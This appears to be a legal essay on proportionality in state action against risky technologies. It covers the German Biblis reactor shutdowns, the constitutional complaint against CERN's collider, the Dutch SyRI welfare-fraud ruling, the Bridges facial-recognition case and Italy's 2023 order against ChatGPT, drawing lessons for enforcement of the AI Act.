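On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactor cores melted down. Within days the German government announced a three-month moratorium for the country's oldest reactors. State supervisory authorities had to carry it out, and on 18 March Hesse's environment ministry ordered RWE Power to shut down unit A of its Biblis plant immediately. Unit B was already offline for maintenance, so the ministry prohibited RWE from restarting it during the three months. A reactor safety commission was to use the time to reassess the residual risks of both units in light of Fukushima, according to the Hessischer Landtag's *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (2016), the report of a parliamentary inquiry in Hesse.

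The ministry relied on section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the supervisory authority act if a plant breaches the Act or its licence, or if the plant's condition may create radiation dangers. The government argued that a suspicion of danger was enough. Öko-Institut (2011), a research institute with roots in the anti-nuclear movement, found this untenable. It objected that even a suspicion requires a comprehensive assessment of the plant, and that nobody had made one for any of the seven reactors.

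RWE sued on 1 April, and in February 2013 the Higher Administrative Court of Hesse held the orders unlawful. The ministry had not properly heard RWE before acting and did not correct this procedural failing during the case. The substantive failings were more serious: the conditions of section 19(3) were not met, the ministry had not exercised its discretion properly, and the measure was disproportionate. According to the Hessischer Landtag, the court treated the procedural and substantive failings as independent grounds, either of which was enough to defeat the orders. Hesse tried to appeal, but the Federal Administrative Court refused on 20 December 2013. *Relevanz von Verfahrensfehlern und Anlagensicherheit*, by Gärditz, discusses that decision as a case about procedural errors.

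A hearing would have taken a few days, and in a real emergency an authority can usually hold one afterwards. The ministry's failure to show a danger was harder to fix. Its final order contained no safety analysis, and its officials had noted that the events in Japan did not carry over directly to Biblis. The licence already covered the residual risk of running the plant. An authority that wants to stop a licensed activity because of that same risk has to explain what has changed at the plant in question, and cannot rely on a tsunami in Japan alone.

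The order would have been hard to justify as proportionate even with some evidence. The ministry stopped the reactor so that experts could review it, but they can do much of such a review while a plant is running. The order also affected the two reactors unequally. Biblis A lost practically all the operating time it had left before a long maintenance stop due to begin on 17 June, while Biblis B, which was due to restart on 22 May, lost about four weeks.

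So even a short suspension is open to challenge. In *Pfizer*, the Council had a partial scientific assessment and could explain why it read the evidence differently from its experts, while the ministry in Hesse had only announced that an assessment would follow.

### Parliament closes the same reactors

Biblis never restarted. In summer 2011 parliament amended the Atomic Energy Act, and on 6 August both units permanently lost their right to produce power. RWE, E.ON and Vattenfall went to the Constitutional Court and argued that parliament had no more evidence than the ministry had. They were right about that, but the court ruled against them on the main point.

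The dispute concerned two allowances for generating electricity. A 2002 law required a phase-out of nuclear power but set no end date. It gave each plant a fixed amount of electricity that it could still produce, and the owner could transfer any unused part to a newer plant. In late 2010 a new government added enough for each plant to run for about twelve more years. After Fukushima, parliament cancelled this addition and set closing dates for the first time.

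The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) applied all four steps of the proportionality test to the amendment. The amendment aimed to end nuclear power "at the earliest possible date" and so reduce the residual risk. The judges accepted this aim as legitimate even if it rested only on a political reassessment. Fixed shutdown dates clearly served the aim, since the court considered the reduction in risk from German plants, even though reactors just across the border would still expose Germans to some risk. The amendment also readily met the necessity requirement. Better safety equipment would have burdened the companies less, but even a well-equipped plant would still carry some risk during twelve more years of operation.

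The court weighed the companies' loss against people's lives and health and the natural environment. The loss was very large, at more than 1,804 terawatt-hours of electricity, but the court gave it little weight because the companies had done nothing to earn the extension. Parliament had granted it for reasons of energy policy and cancelled it within months, before the companies could adapt their business to it for the long term.

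The companies called it irrational to extend the plants' lives in December and revoke the extension the following summer without a new finding about German reactors. The court answered that whether to tolerate a technology with an extremely low probability of extremely extensive damage is largely a political decision that depends on public acceptance. Parliament may respond when a distant accident changes how people see a known risk. But the court said that fear alone does not justify a serious interference with fundamental rights, which needs weighty reasons based on realistically recognisable risks. The risk of a meltdown met that condition because everybody had always agreed that it existed.

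The ministry and parliament therefore closed the same reactors on much the same evidence, but only parliament acted lawfully. The ministry had to apply the existing line between danger and residual risk, which parliament could move. National authorities and the AI Office are in the ministry's position when they enforce the AI Act. If the public simply no longer wants to accept a kind of AI system, it is up to legislators to ban it, as they did with systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent.

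### What Germany had to pay for

The court did not treat the closures as an expropriation, because the state had not acquired anything for itself or anyone else. But it found two ways in which parliament had burdened the companies too heavily without compensating them.

Vattenfall and RWE could no longer generate their full 2002 electricity allowance in their own plants. They stood to lose between 81,000 and 88,000 gigawatt-hours, about eight and a half years of one plant's output, while E.ON and EnBW had capacity to spare. This allowance deserved much stronger protection than the 2010 extension. Parliament had granted it to make the phase-out fair to the owners, and they were entitled to rely on it. The public had little to gain from taking it away, since the amount was small compared with the roughly 262 plant-years of output the 2002 law had allowed in total. Parliament could also have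 avoided the loss by staggering the closing dates differently.

The other defect concerned money the companies had invested in their plants because of the extension. The court protected investments made between 28 October 2010, when parliament voted for the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the government gave notice of the moratorium. It did not protect earlier investments, because the extension was then only a bill, or later ones, because the companies had been warned.

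The closing dates stayed in force, and the court gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to correct the law. Parliament's first attempt failed, and in 2020 the court ordered it to try again. In 2021 the government settled with the four companies for about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion and dropped an international arbitration claim against Germany. RWE received €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million.

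Compensation can thus make a measure proportionate when it would otherwise fail at the balancing step. The Bundesverfassungsgericht allows this only exceptionally, where the public interest justifies the measure itself and only the burden on particular owners is too great. Even then, the state should look for exemptions and transitional periods before it offers money. A regulator that suspends an AI system will rarely have a budget for compensation, but a legislature that bans a whole category of systems could set aside money for companies that invested in reliance on earlier rules.

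### The complaint against CERN

In the collider case, a citizen relied on the state's duty to protect because she wanted to force the state to act, not to stop it from acting as the nuclear companies did. She was a German living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN planned to collide protons in its new Large Hadron Collider at energies that no laboratory had reached. According to one theory of gravity, this could create miniature black holes. She feared that one might swallow the Earth, in the worst case within five years. She wanted Germany, a member state of CERN, to press CERN to limit the collider to the energy that older accelerators had already used safely.

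Most physicists saw no danger. They were not sure the collider would produce black holes at all, and expected any that appeared to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. Even if that theory was wrong, cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions in the atmosphere since the Earth began, without harm. White dwarfs and neutron stars, which are very dense, could not exist if such black holes could destroy them. KIT, the technical university in Karlsruhe, hosts a German summary of CERN's safety review, in which the reviewers conclude that whatever happens in the collider has already happened countless times in nature.

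In its order of 18 February 2010 (2 BvR 2502/08), the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) began with principles that sound favourable to the complainant. The greater the potential harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must protect people. If a scientific project could lead to an apocalyptic disaster, that outcome must be practically excluded according to the state of science and technology. If experts discuss a comprehensible way for it to happen, or cannot fully exclude one, the state must take precautions and refrain from taking part in the project itself.

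But the court declined to take up the complaint, because she had not shown that there was any danger for these principles to apply to. In AFP's report, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the court's reason was that she could not give "a coherent account" of how her fears would come about. To get further, she would have had to do the following:

- describe a causal chain from the experiment to the disaster that others could check independently;
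- deal with the arguments against it at an adequate scientific level, instead of relying on a general distrust of the laws of physics;
- avoid supporting assumptions that contradict the established knowledge of the field.

Part of her case rested on ideas such as an "atto-quasar" that, by her own account, nobody had published or worked out in outline. She also argued that the state had to refute the warning by experiment before CERN could go on. The court rejected this because otherwise anyone could stop any research project by inventing a suitable warning. The size of the feared disaster did not lower these minimum requirements. In the reactor cases, by contrast, nobody disputed that reactors contain deadly radioactivity, and the argument was only about whether engineers could control it.

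The court therefore never weighed the end of the world against the value of particle physics. It could hardly have done so sensibly, because any probability above zero, multiplied by the loss of everyone, might outweigh almost any experiment. The court also thought the weighing was the government's job. The government must consider all tenable scientific views and carry out a risk analysis, but it may rely on established knowledge. Judges check whether it has done this but do not settle scientific disputes.

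This is a sensible division of labour, but it makes almost everything depend on whether a warning is coherent. The state could be obliged to keep out of a project altogether if the warning is coherent, but need not even investigate further if it is not. The court in *Pfizer* made a similar threshold decisive by barring action on purely hypothetical risks. The complainant's warning fell far short of the requirement, but a respected physicist with a published minority theory would have presented a much harder case.

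### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

The experts' reassurance was itself an argument that could contain mistakes. According to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, a court in North Rhine-Westphalia later relied on CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008 to hold that a hazard was impossible by the state of science. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, had already explained why such a statement proves less than it seems to. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster really gives the probability on the assumption that the calculation, the model and the underlying theory are all adequate. For the probability of the disaster itself, one also has to count the cases where they are not:

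P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X means that the disaster happens, A means that the safety argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The report looks very solid, so we allow only a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. Even if it is flawed, a disaster is still unlikely, so we allow one in a thousand for that too:

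P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001001

The risk is now just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. A lower calculated probability would barely reduce it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote an important safety analysis of the collider, gave probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰. Replacing one in a billion with that number still gives a risk of one in a million.

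One in a thousand is a plausible estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. That figure comes from medicine and biology, so it may be too high for physics, but many flawed papers are never retracted. The designers of the American Castle Bravo bomb test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 because they had left out the contribution of one type of lithium.

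The history of an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, only partly supports the argument. Physicists had inferred that it was safe partly because the Earth had survived natural collisions for so long. Five years after the machine started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that this was weak evidence, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected the analysis and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. The experts had missed a serious flaw, but correcting it revealed no danger. Most flaws are probably like this, so the chance of disaster given a flaw matters as much as the chance of the flaw.

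### Would this prohibit dropping a pencil?

A decision should depend on how much the action adds to the risk of disaster. This answers the obvious objection that the equation would admit any disaster somebody can imagine. For example, no one can prove with absolute certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do this, so the world seems just as likely to end if you hold on to it. The two risks cancel out, so dropping the pencil adds no risk.

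To test this answer, it helps to vary the inputs. The last column uses the world population of 6.5 billion in the 2008 paper.

| Case | Calculated risk | Chance of a flaw | Chance of disaster if flawed | Overall risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million | 6,500 |
| A far smaller calculated risk | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 6,500 |
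| Three independent safety arguments | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a billion | 6.5 |
| A far-fetched way for the disaster to happen | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion | 6.5 |

The equation does not turn every imagined disaster into a serious risk. In the last row, the possibility of error adds almost nothing. But the first and last rows differ only in the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which nobody can measure. The authors concede that we have very little idea what it was for the collider. Someone who fears the experiment can put in one in a thousand, someone who wants to run it can put in one in a billion, and the equation can't show which of them is right.

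The answer about the pencil works because nobody has proposed a mechanism. Suppose a campaigner invents one, say an unknown force that the graphite releases on impact. Dropping the pencil now looks very slightly more dangerous than holding it, so the risks no longer cancel out exactly. We would have to decide how much an invented story should raise the probability, and the paper has no rule for that. The Constitutional Court's requirements partly solve this problem, because a story that nobody can check, and that ignores the evidence against it, gives us hardly any reason to change our estimate.

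The court's real disagreement with Ord and colleagues is over how to treat a mechanism that physicists have discussed and rejected. The court lets the government rely on established physics and counts the chance that the physics is wrong as residual risk. Ord and colleagues think that chance may be most of the risk. The court's position is easier to defend as a rule for judges than as an account of the danger, since judges have no way to estimate how often well-tested theories fail. A government carrying out a risk analysis can at least try to estimate this, and its duty to exhaust its sources of knowledge is a reason to do so.

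The third row of the table shows a way to take error seriously without stopping the activity, which is to find more arguments. If three independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. CERN's case was somewhat like this, because the argument from dense stars does not depend on Hawking radiation. Real arguments are never fully independent, since they share theories and often authors, so the true gain is smaller. Ord and colleagues wanted a group that included people from outside physics to do further analysis before the collider went ahead, but they did not call for a ban. For high-stakes assessments in general, they recommended that one team estimate the risk while another tries to prove the danger.

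## A welfare-fraud algorithm stopped by a court: SyRI

Campaigners in the Netherlands won a court case against SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, "system risk indication"), a government system that searched linked government records for people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government would not reveal how SyRI worked, so the judges could not tell whether it intruded on people's privacy more than it should, and they counted this against the government. The campaigners won without showing that SyRI had made any mistakes, whereas the complainant in the CERN case ten years earlier lost because she could not show that the collider was dangerous.

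### How SyRI flagged people

Dutch agencies linked records to find fraud for about ten years before SyRI had its own law. In a project that began in 2005, they used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Parliament gave SyRI a legal basis from 2014 without a debate, according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, although two official advisers had objected that the rules hardly limited the data the agencies could use.

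A project started when two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the minister of social affairs to run SyRI for them. It then went as follows:

1. The bodies sent in their files. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing and fines.
2. A foundation called the Information Bureau replaced names and addresses with codes, linked the files and applied a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs, and anyone above a set score became a potential hit.
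3. The Bureau restored the identities of the hits and sent their data to the ministry, where analysts looked for connections and removed false positives.
4. The ministry issued a risk report on anyone it considered worth investigating. The bodies in the project could use the report, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it.

The government published only a few examples of warning signs, such as having several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering several vehicles in a short time. A risk report was not a finding of fraud, and an agency could not penalise anyone based on it alone. But the ministry could keep the report for up to two years, and nobody had to tell the person concerned that it existed.

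The agencies mostly targeted whole neighbourhoods. Between 2008 and 2014 they completed 21 projects with SyRI or its forerunners, 19 of them aimed at particular areas. Five more projects followed under the new law, including two in Rotterdam and one in Haarlem. The state confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The campaigners objected that inspectors who look harder in poor areas will find more irregularities there, which seems to confirm that these are the right areas to search.

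The campaigners' coalition included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, Privacy First and an organisation representing psychotherapy patients. The trade union federation FNV joined them, and Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, wrote to the court in support. Two well-known writers also sued in their own names, but the court turned them away because they could not point to any concrete sign that SyRI had processed their data. Hardly anyone could have, since the system was not designed to tell people when it did. The case could still proceed because Dutch law lets organisations sue in the general interest.

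### What the campaigners had to prove

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. Under its second paragraph, a state may interfere only if the interference has a proper basis in law, serves one of several listed aims and is "necessary in a democratic society". Courts read the last condition as requiring a pressing social need, proportionality and subsidiarity. Subsidiarity corresponds to the necessity step.

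The Hague District Court decided *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* on 5 February 2020. The judges said they would review the legislation fully but with some restraint, because the choice belonged to parliament. Both sides accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. The judges also found a pressing need, citing uncontested estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud.

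The campaigners argued that the SyRI projects had achieved nothing and that agencies should instead check applications more strictly at the start. The judges rejected both arguments, holding that the state did not have to establish in advance that SyRI was effective, and that the campaigners had not shown that stricter checks would solve enough of the problem. So up to this point the gaps in the evidence counted against the campaigners, although the state had run the projects and was in the best position to know their results.

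This was generous to the state. It makes sense not to demand proof of effectiveness from a new system, but the agencies had been using SyRI and its forerunners for more than ten years. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that SyRI apparently never uncovered much fraud. If so, it had little benefit to weigh against the intrusion. The court could have asked for figures on the fraud detected before weighing the two.

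### Secrecy in the balance

The Hague District Court ruled against the state on the question of fair balance. The state said that SyRI merely compared existing records using a simple decision tree, while the campaigners described a dragnet that used data mining and deep learning, a technique in which software learns patterns for itself. The court could not tell who was right because the state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, or offered anything else the judges could verify. The judges called this "a deliberate choice of the State". They assumed in the state's favour that it was not using deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would allow it to start.

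Because of the secrecy, people in the searched areas who had a risk report did not know what had triggered it and could hardly defend themselves. People without a report could not check whether the agencies had been entitled to use their data. Nobody outside the government could see whether the model was picking out people with low incomes or an immigrant background. The court found a risk that this was happening but did not conclude that it was, and it had no means of assessing whether the state had the risk under control. The analysts' check for false positives did not reassure the judges, because how they made the final selection was also secret.

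The judges concluded that they had too little information to say that the intrusion from SyRI would always be proportionate. They did not find that its burden was greater than its benefit. They had to consider every project the agencies might run because the campaigners had challenged the legislation itself, which had to contain enough safeguards for all of them.

The court might have accepted the secrecy of SyRI's model if other legal safeguards had made up for it, but SyRI lacked them. Each agency decided whether its own files were necessary for a project, and no independent body reviewed the combined files beforehand. A committee advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraudsters. The state had also not carried out a data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks to people's rights) for each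 project, even though there had been only five, and it could not explain why.

The government said it needed secrecy because people would otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. This is a fair reason for not publishing the indicators, but it doesn't explain why the state withheld evidence of how well they worked. It could have, without revealing the indicators, published the share of flagged people who turned out to have broken the rules and how that share differed between groups. It could also have let an independent body inspect the model in confidence.

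The court declared the provisions on SyRI non-binding for the claimant organisations and the people whose interests they represent. It left the general rules on data exchange between agencies in place. It also refused to order the state to destroy the data or disclose the models, although the claimants had won largely because the model was secret.

The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. Several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already abandoned it in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit, according to Privacy First's *SyRI risk profiling*. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the judgment has few direct legal consequences for other fraud-detection systems, and that a more transparent system might survive a court challenge.

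### Facial recognition in Cardiff

Six months later, English judges reached almost the opposite result on balancing. South Wales Police had been testing live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and almost immediately deletes those that do not match. The police used it about 50 times between 2017 and 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020). Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had been near the cameras twice, once on a Cardiff shopping street and once at a defence exhibition.

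English courts ask the same four questions about proportionality in slightly different words, and the parties disputed only the last, fair balance, on appeal. The first deployment had led to two arrests. The second had identified a person who had made a bomb threat at the same event a year earlier. The police had not wrongly arrested anyone or tried to identify Bridges, and the system had discarded his data almost immediately. The Court of Appeal agreed with the lower court that the benefits outweighed the small intrusion.

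Bridges's lawyer argued that the judges should count everyone the cameras had scanned. The judges answered that Bridges had complained only about the effect on himself. They said that balancing "is not a question of simple multiplication" and that a negligible effect does not count for more because other people experience it too.

This is a questionable way to weigh a technology used on many people. The judges compared the benefits to the whole community with the harm to one person at a time, so a system that does a very small wrong to millions of people could pass every time. They did accept that it may be right to count everyone affected when somebody challenges a general policy. They also didn't need to address proportionality to decide the case, because they had already found the police's use of the technology unlawful.

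The police's use of the cameras was unlawful partly because no rules properly limited where they could use them or whom they could put on a watchlist. An interference with so little basis in law fails before a court considers proportionality. The police's data protection impact assessment was also defective because it assumed they were complying with Article 8.

The third failing was that the police had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased. British public bodies have an equality duty, which requires them to take reasonable steps to find out whether a policy might disadvantage people because of their race or sex. A police officer had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and had seen no sign of bias. But to measure bias he would have needed to know who had walked past without setting off an alert, and the system had deleted those people's data to protect their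 privacy. NEC, the Japanese company that supplied the software, treated the details of its training data as a commercial secret. The judges found this understandable, but held that it did not release the police from their own duty to investigate. The judges had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but said that relying on that lack of evidence was "to put the cart before the horse", because the duty was meant to make the police find out.

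Both courts therefore held a lack of knowledge against the state, but under different tests. The Hague court could not follow what happened to people's data, so it found no fair balance. The court in *Bridges* knew what had happened to Bridges's data, so it could assess proportionality, and it counted the lack of knowledge under the equality duty instead.

The Court of Appeal declared the use unlawful but did not order the police to stop. A force can fix defects like these by writing clearer rules and testing its software. London's Metropolitan Police adopted a new policy in 2024 with criteria for watchlists and locations. Two claimants challenged it in the High Court and lost (*The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*, 2026). Officers had stopped one of them, Shaun Thompson, after the system mistook him for his brother, and had threatened to arrest him when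 he declined to give his fingerprints. The claimants did not challenge the policy's proportionality, so the court never decided whether the police needed to use the technology in this way, as Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

### The same software in a regulator's case

Suppose nobody had sued the police, and an EU authority had instead ordered NEC to withdraw the software because it might misidentify people from ethnic minorities more often. The authority has the same evidence as the Court of Appeal. An expert says such programs can be biased, but he can't assess this one because NEC keeps the training data secret. In *Bridges*, that evidence was enough for the police to lose on the equality duty. Here the authority would probably lose, because *Pfizer* requires it to support the alleged risk with scientific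 data, and it has none on this product.

| | The state uses the system | The state orders a company to stop |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a justification | The interference with people's rights | The interference with the company's business |
| Who has to justify it | The public body | The authority |
| Who holds the best evidence | The public body or its supplier | The company |
| Effect of missing evidence | Weighs against keeping the system on | Weighs against the order |

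The state has to justify using the system either way, but someone else may hold the evidence. The Dutch government held the evidence itself, so withholding it hurt its own case. NEC would hold the evidence but would not have to justify the system's use. Unless lawmakers shift that burden to providers, a company in NEC's position may do better by disclosing as little as it can.

Missing evidence does not settle every case in this way. The Council won in *Pfizer* despite large gaps in the science, and the Dutch state did not have to prove that SyRI worked. An authority can also try to fill the gap before it orders a withdrawal, by testing the software itself or by requiring technical documents and data from the supplier under Regulation 2019/1020. Requiring documents and data burdens the company far less than losing its market, so the authority can justify it on weaker evidence. If the company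 refused, that would not prove that the software is biased, but the company would find it harder to argue that a milder measure, such as continued sale with monitoring, would protect people equally well.

Placing the burden on the state also does not stop a system until somebody brings a case and wins. SyRI's legal basis had been in force for six years when the court in The Hague struck it down, nearly two years after the campaigners issued their summons.

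## Italy's orders against ChatGPT and other chatbots

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, signed an urgent order against it without hearing OpenAI first. Unlike SyRI's opponents, the Garante did not need a court to stop the system. After the order, OpenAI blocked its users in Italy for four weeks.

### The urgent order

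The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows national authorities to warn or reprimand a company, order it to comply by a set date, or fine it. Under Article 58(2)(f), they can also impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". Processing means almost anything a company does with personal data, so a limitation can range from stopping one use of one type of data to a complete ban. According to the GDPR's recitals, each measure must be appropriate, necessary and proportionate, and the authority should hear from those affected before imposing it.

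A panel of four normally makes the Garante's decisions. If a matter is too urgent to wait for the panel to meet, the president may act alone, but his order retroactively loses effect unless the panel ratifies it at its next meeting, within thirty days. The panel ratified this order on 8 April.

The order is very short. It lists these failings, according to the machine translations in Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023*:

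- OpenAI did not tell users, or the other people whose data it had collected, what it did with the data.
- It had no suitable legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT's statements about people were not always true.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum of 13, so younger children could get unsuitable answers.

The president extended the limitation to all personal data of people in Italy, citing the missing age check and the violations as a whole. He did not discuss any narrower measure or explain the urgency. Carlo Blengino, a lawyer, objected to this within days on the mailing list of Nexa (2023), a research centre in Turin. The public announcement did suggest a reason, a data breach on 20 March that had affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, as reported in AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante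 stop a ChatGPT* (2023). But the order doesn't mention the breach, and OpenAI had already fixed the fault that caused it.

The order limited OpenAI's data processing but did not require it to switch ChatGPT off. But ChatGPT cannot answer a question without processing what the user types, so the limit led to a suspension of the whole service in Italy. OpenAI blocked access from the country and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

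### Nine conditions and a fine

OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 3 April, and its top managers met the panel by video two days later. On 11 April the panel set nine conditions in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It would suspend the limitation once OpenAI had met the first seven, for which the company had until 30 April:

- publish a notice explaining how it trains its models on personal data, and show users a privacy notice when they register or return;
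- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead;
- offer forms for objecting to the use of one's data, and for having false statements corrected or, where that was technically impossible, one's data erased;
- ask all users in Italy for their age and turn away those who gave one under 18.

The last two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May.

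ChatGPT became available again in Italy on 28 April. OpenAI had promised to make its privacy policy easier to find and to give people in the EU a new form for keeping their data out of training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million (Nairametrics, *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT*, 2024). The Garante found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had not informed people properly or checked ages, had not reported the March breach to it, and had not carried out the media campaign. It also ordered a new six-month campaign.

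OpenAI sued in Rome. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine, provided that OpenAI supplied a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision. OpenAI had argued, among other things, that the fine was unfair and the new campaign disproportionate. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) did not examine either point, because it held that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case. Under the GDPR, a company established in an EU country deals mainly with that country's data protection authority. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision, so the Garante should have sent the case to Ireland.

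The Garante had sent Ireland only the infringements it considered ongoing and had kept those that had ended. The judge found no legal basis for this split. *Establish, Then Escape?* criticises her finding because Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment, in which case no authority could punish it. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) is more optimistic and presumes that the Irish authority will take up the case.

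The lawsuit did not cover the 2023 block, which OpenAI could have challenged within sixty days but negotiated over instead, so the Rome judgment does not settle whether the block was proportionate. The judge mentioned Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets an authority take urgent provisional measures on its own territory even when another country's authority leads. The Garante could therefore still block ChatGPT for up to three months in an emergency, although it could not fine OpenAI for the launch. This is an odd result for proportionality, because a block, unlike a fine, burdens millions of users and not only the company.

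### Getting round the block

Protecting personal data and children is a legitimate aim. Whether a block was suitable depends on whom the Garante wanted to protect. The block kept many Italian users, including children, away from the service, but it did very little for people whose data OpenAI had already used in training. The models stayed the same, and someone in France could still ask ChatGPT about a person in Rome and get a false answer.

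Users could also get round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block. On Google's 0-to-100 index, searches about VPNs were 52 points above the estimate on the first working day and averaged about 21 points above it over the week. The number of Italians using bridges, the unlisted entry points to the anonymity network Tor, rose by roughly 9%. Not everyone who searches for a VPN uses one, and Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures on actual VPN use. Few people use Tor bridges, so the bridge data show that some people got round the block but not how many.

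A block that some people can get around still passes the suitability step, but evasion matters more at the later steps. Each person who evades the block loses its protection but keeps access to the chatbot, so an authority overstates the benefit if it counts every Italian user as protected, and a company overstates the harm if it counts every user as cut off. A VPN can also defeat a milder measure. For example, a twelve-year-old who uses one to appear to be in another country would not see an age check that OpenAI shows only to users in Italy.

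### Could narrower orders have worked?

The Garante could have ordered a milder measure for each failing under Article 58(2)(d), which lets an authority specify how and by when to comply. It used this power on 11 April, when the block was already in place.

| Failing | Possible narrower order | What the Garante accepted in April |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Publish a notice within a week | A notice on the website and at registration |
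| No legal basis for training | Stop training on Italian users' conversations | A different legal basis and forms for objecting |
| False statements about people | Correct or suppress them on request | A form for correction or erasure |
| No age check | Ask for users' ages, or stop new registrations until there is a check | A question about age, with real verification to follow |

The last column makes the block look excessive. OpenAI needed only a few weeks to write notices, build forms and add an age question that children can answer falsely. The Garante's most serious complaint was that the training had no legal basis, yet ChatGPT returned with models trained on the same data. If the Garante could tolerate that on 28 April while its investigation continued, it could have tolerated it on 30 March. On this reading, an order with a deadline would have achieved the same result without cutting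 off users.

But a milder measure has to work equally well, and the same facts can suggest that only the block made OpenAI act so fast. The company had launched ChatGPT in Europe without doing any of these things, yet four days after the order it was asking for a meeting. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the Garante with forcing concrete changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany opened investigations that spring without blocking anything, and by March 2026 none had published a final decision on the launch. The media campaign also supports this reading. Its deadline fell after ChatGPT's return, and it is the condition that the Garante later fined OpenAI for ignoring.

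The block gave the Garante leverage, but threatening one would probably have given it most of the same leverage. It could have sent OpenAI the list of conditions on 30 March and announced a limitation from 14 April if the company had not met them. OpenAI answered the actual order within days, so it would very likely have answered this one too, and Italian users would have kept access in the meantime. Article 79 of the AI Act works in roughly this way, since the authority must turn to the operator first. An immediate block would be easier to justify if the breach had still been exposing payment details, or if OpenAI had ignored earlier questions, but the president's order mentions neither. The block was probably more than the Garante needed, though a court that looked only for manifest error might well have upheld it because it was temporary and the Garante reviewed it within two weeks.

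### What four weeks without ChatGPT cost

Researchers have tried to measure the harm caused by the block, as they have for few other actions against AI systems. They used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records what each user does and when. They compared Italian users with users in nearby countries before and after the block.

The best-known figure comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which studied about 8,000 users and reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days. But this figure counts only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, and only about 2.4% of these users released anything on a given day. Their other activity did not change significantly, and the drop in releases had disappeared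 by midweek.

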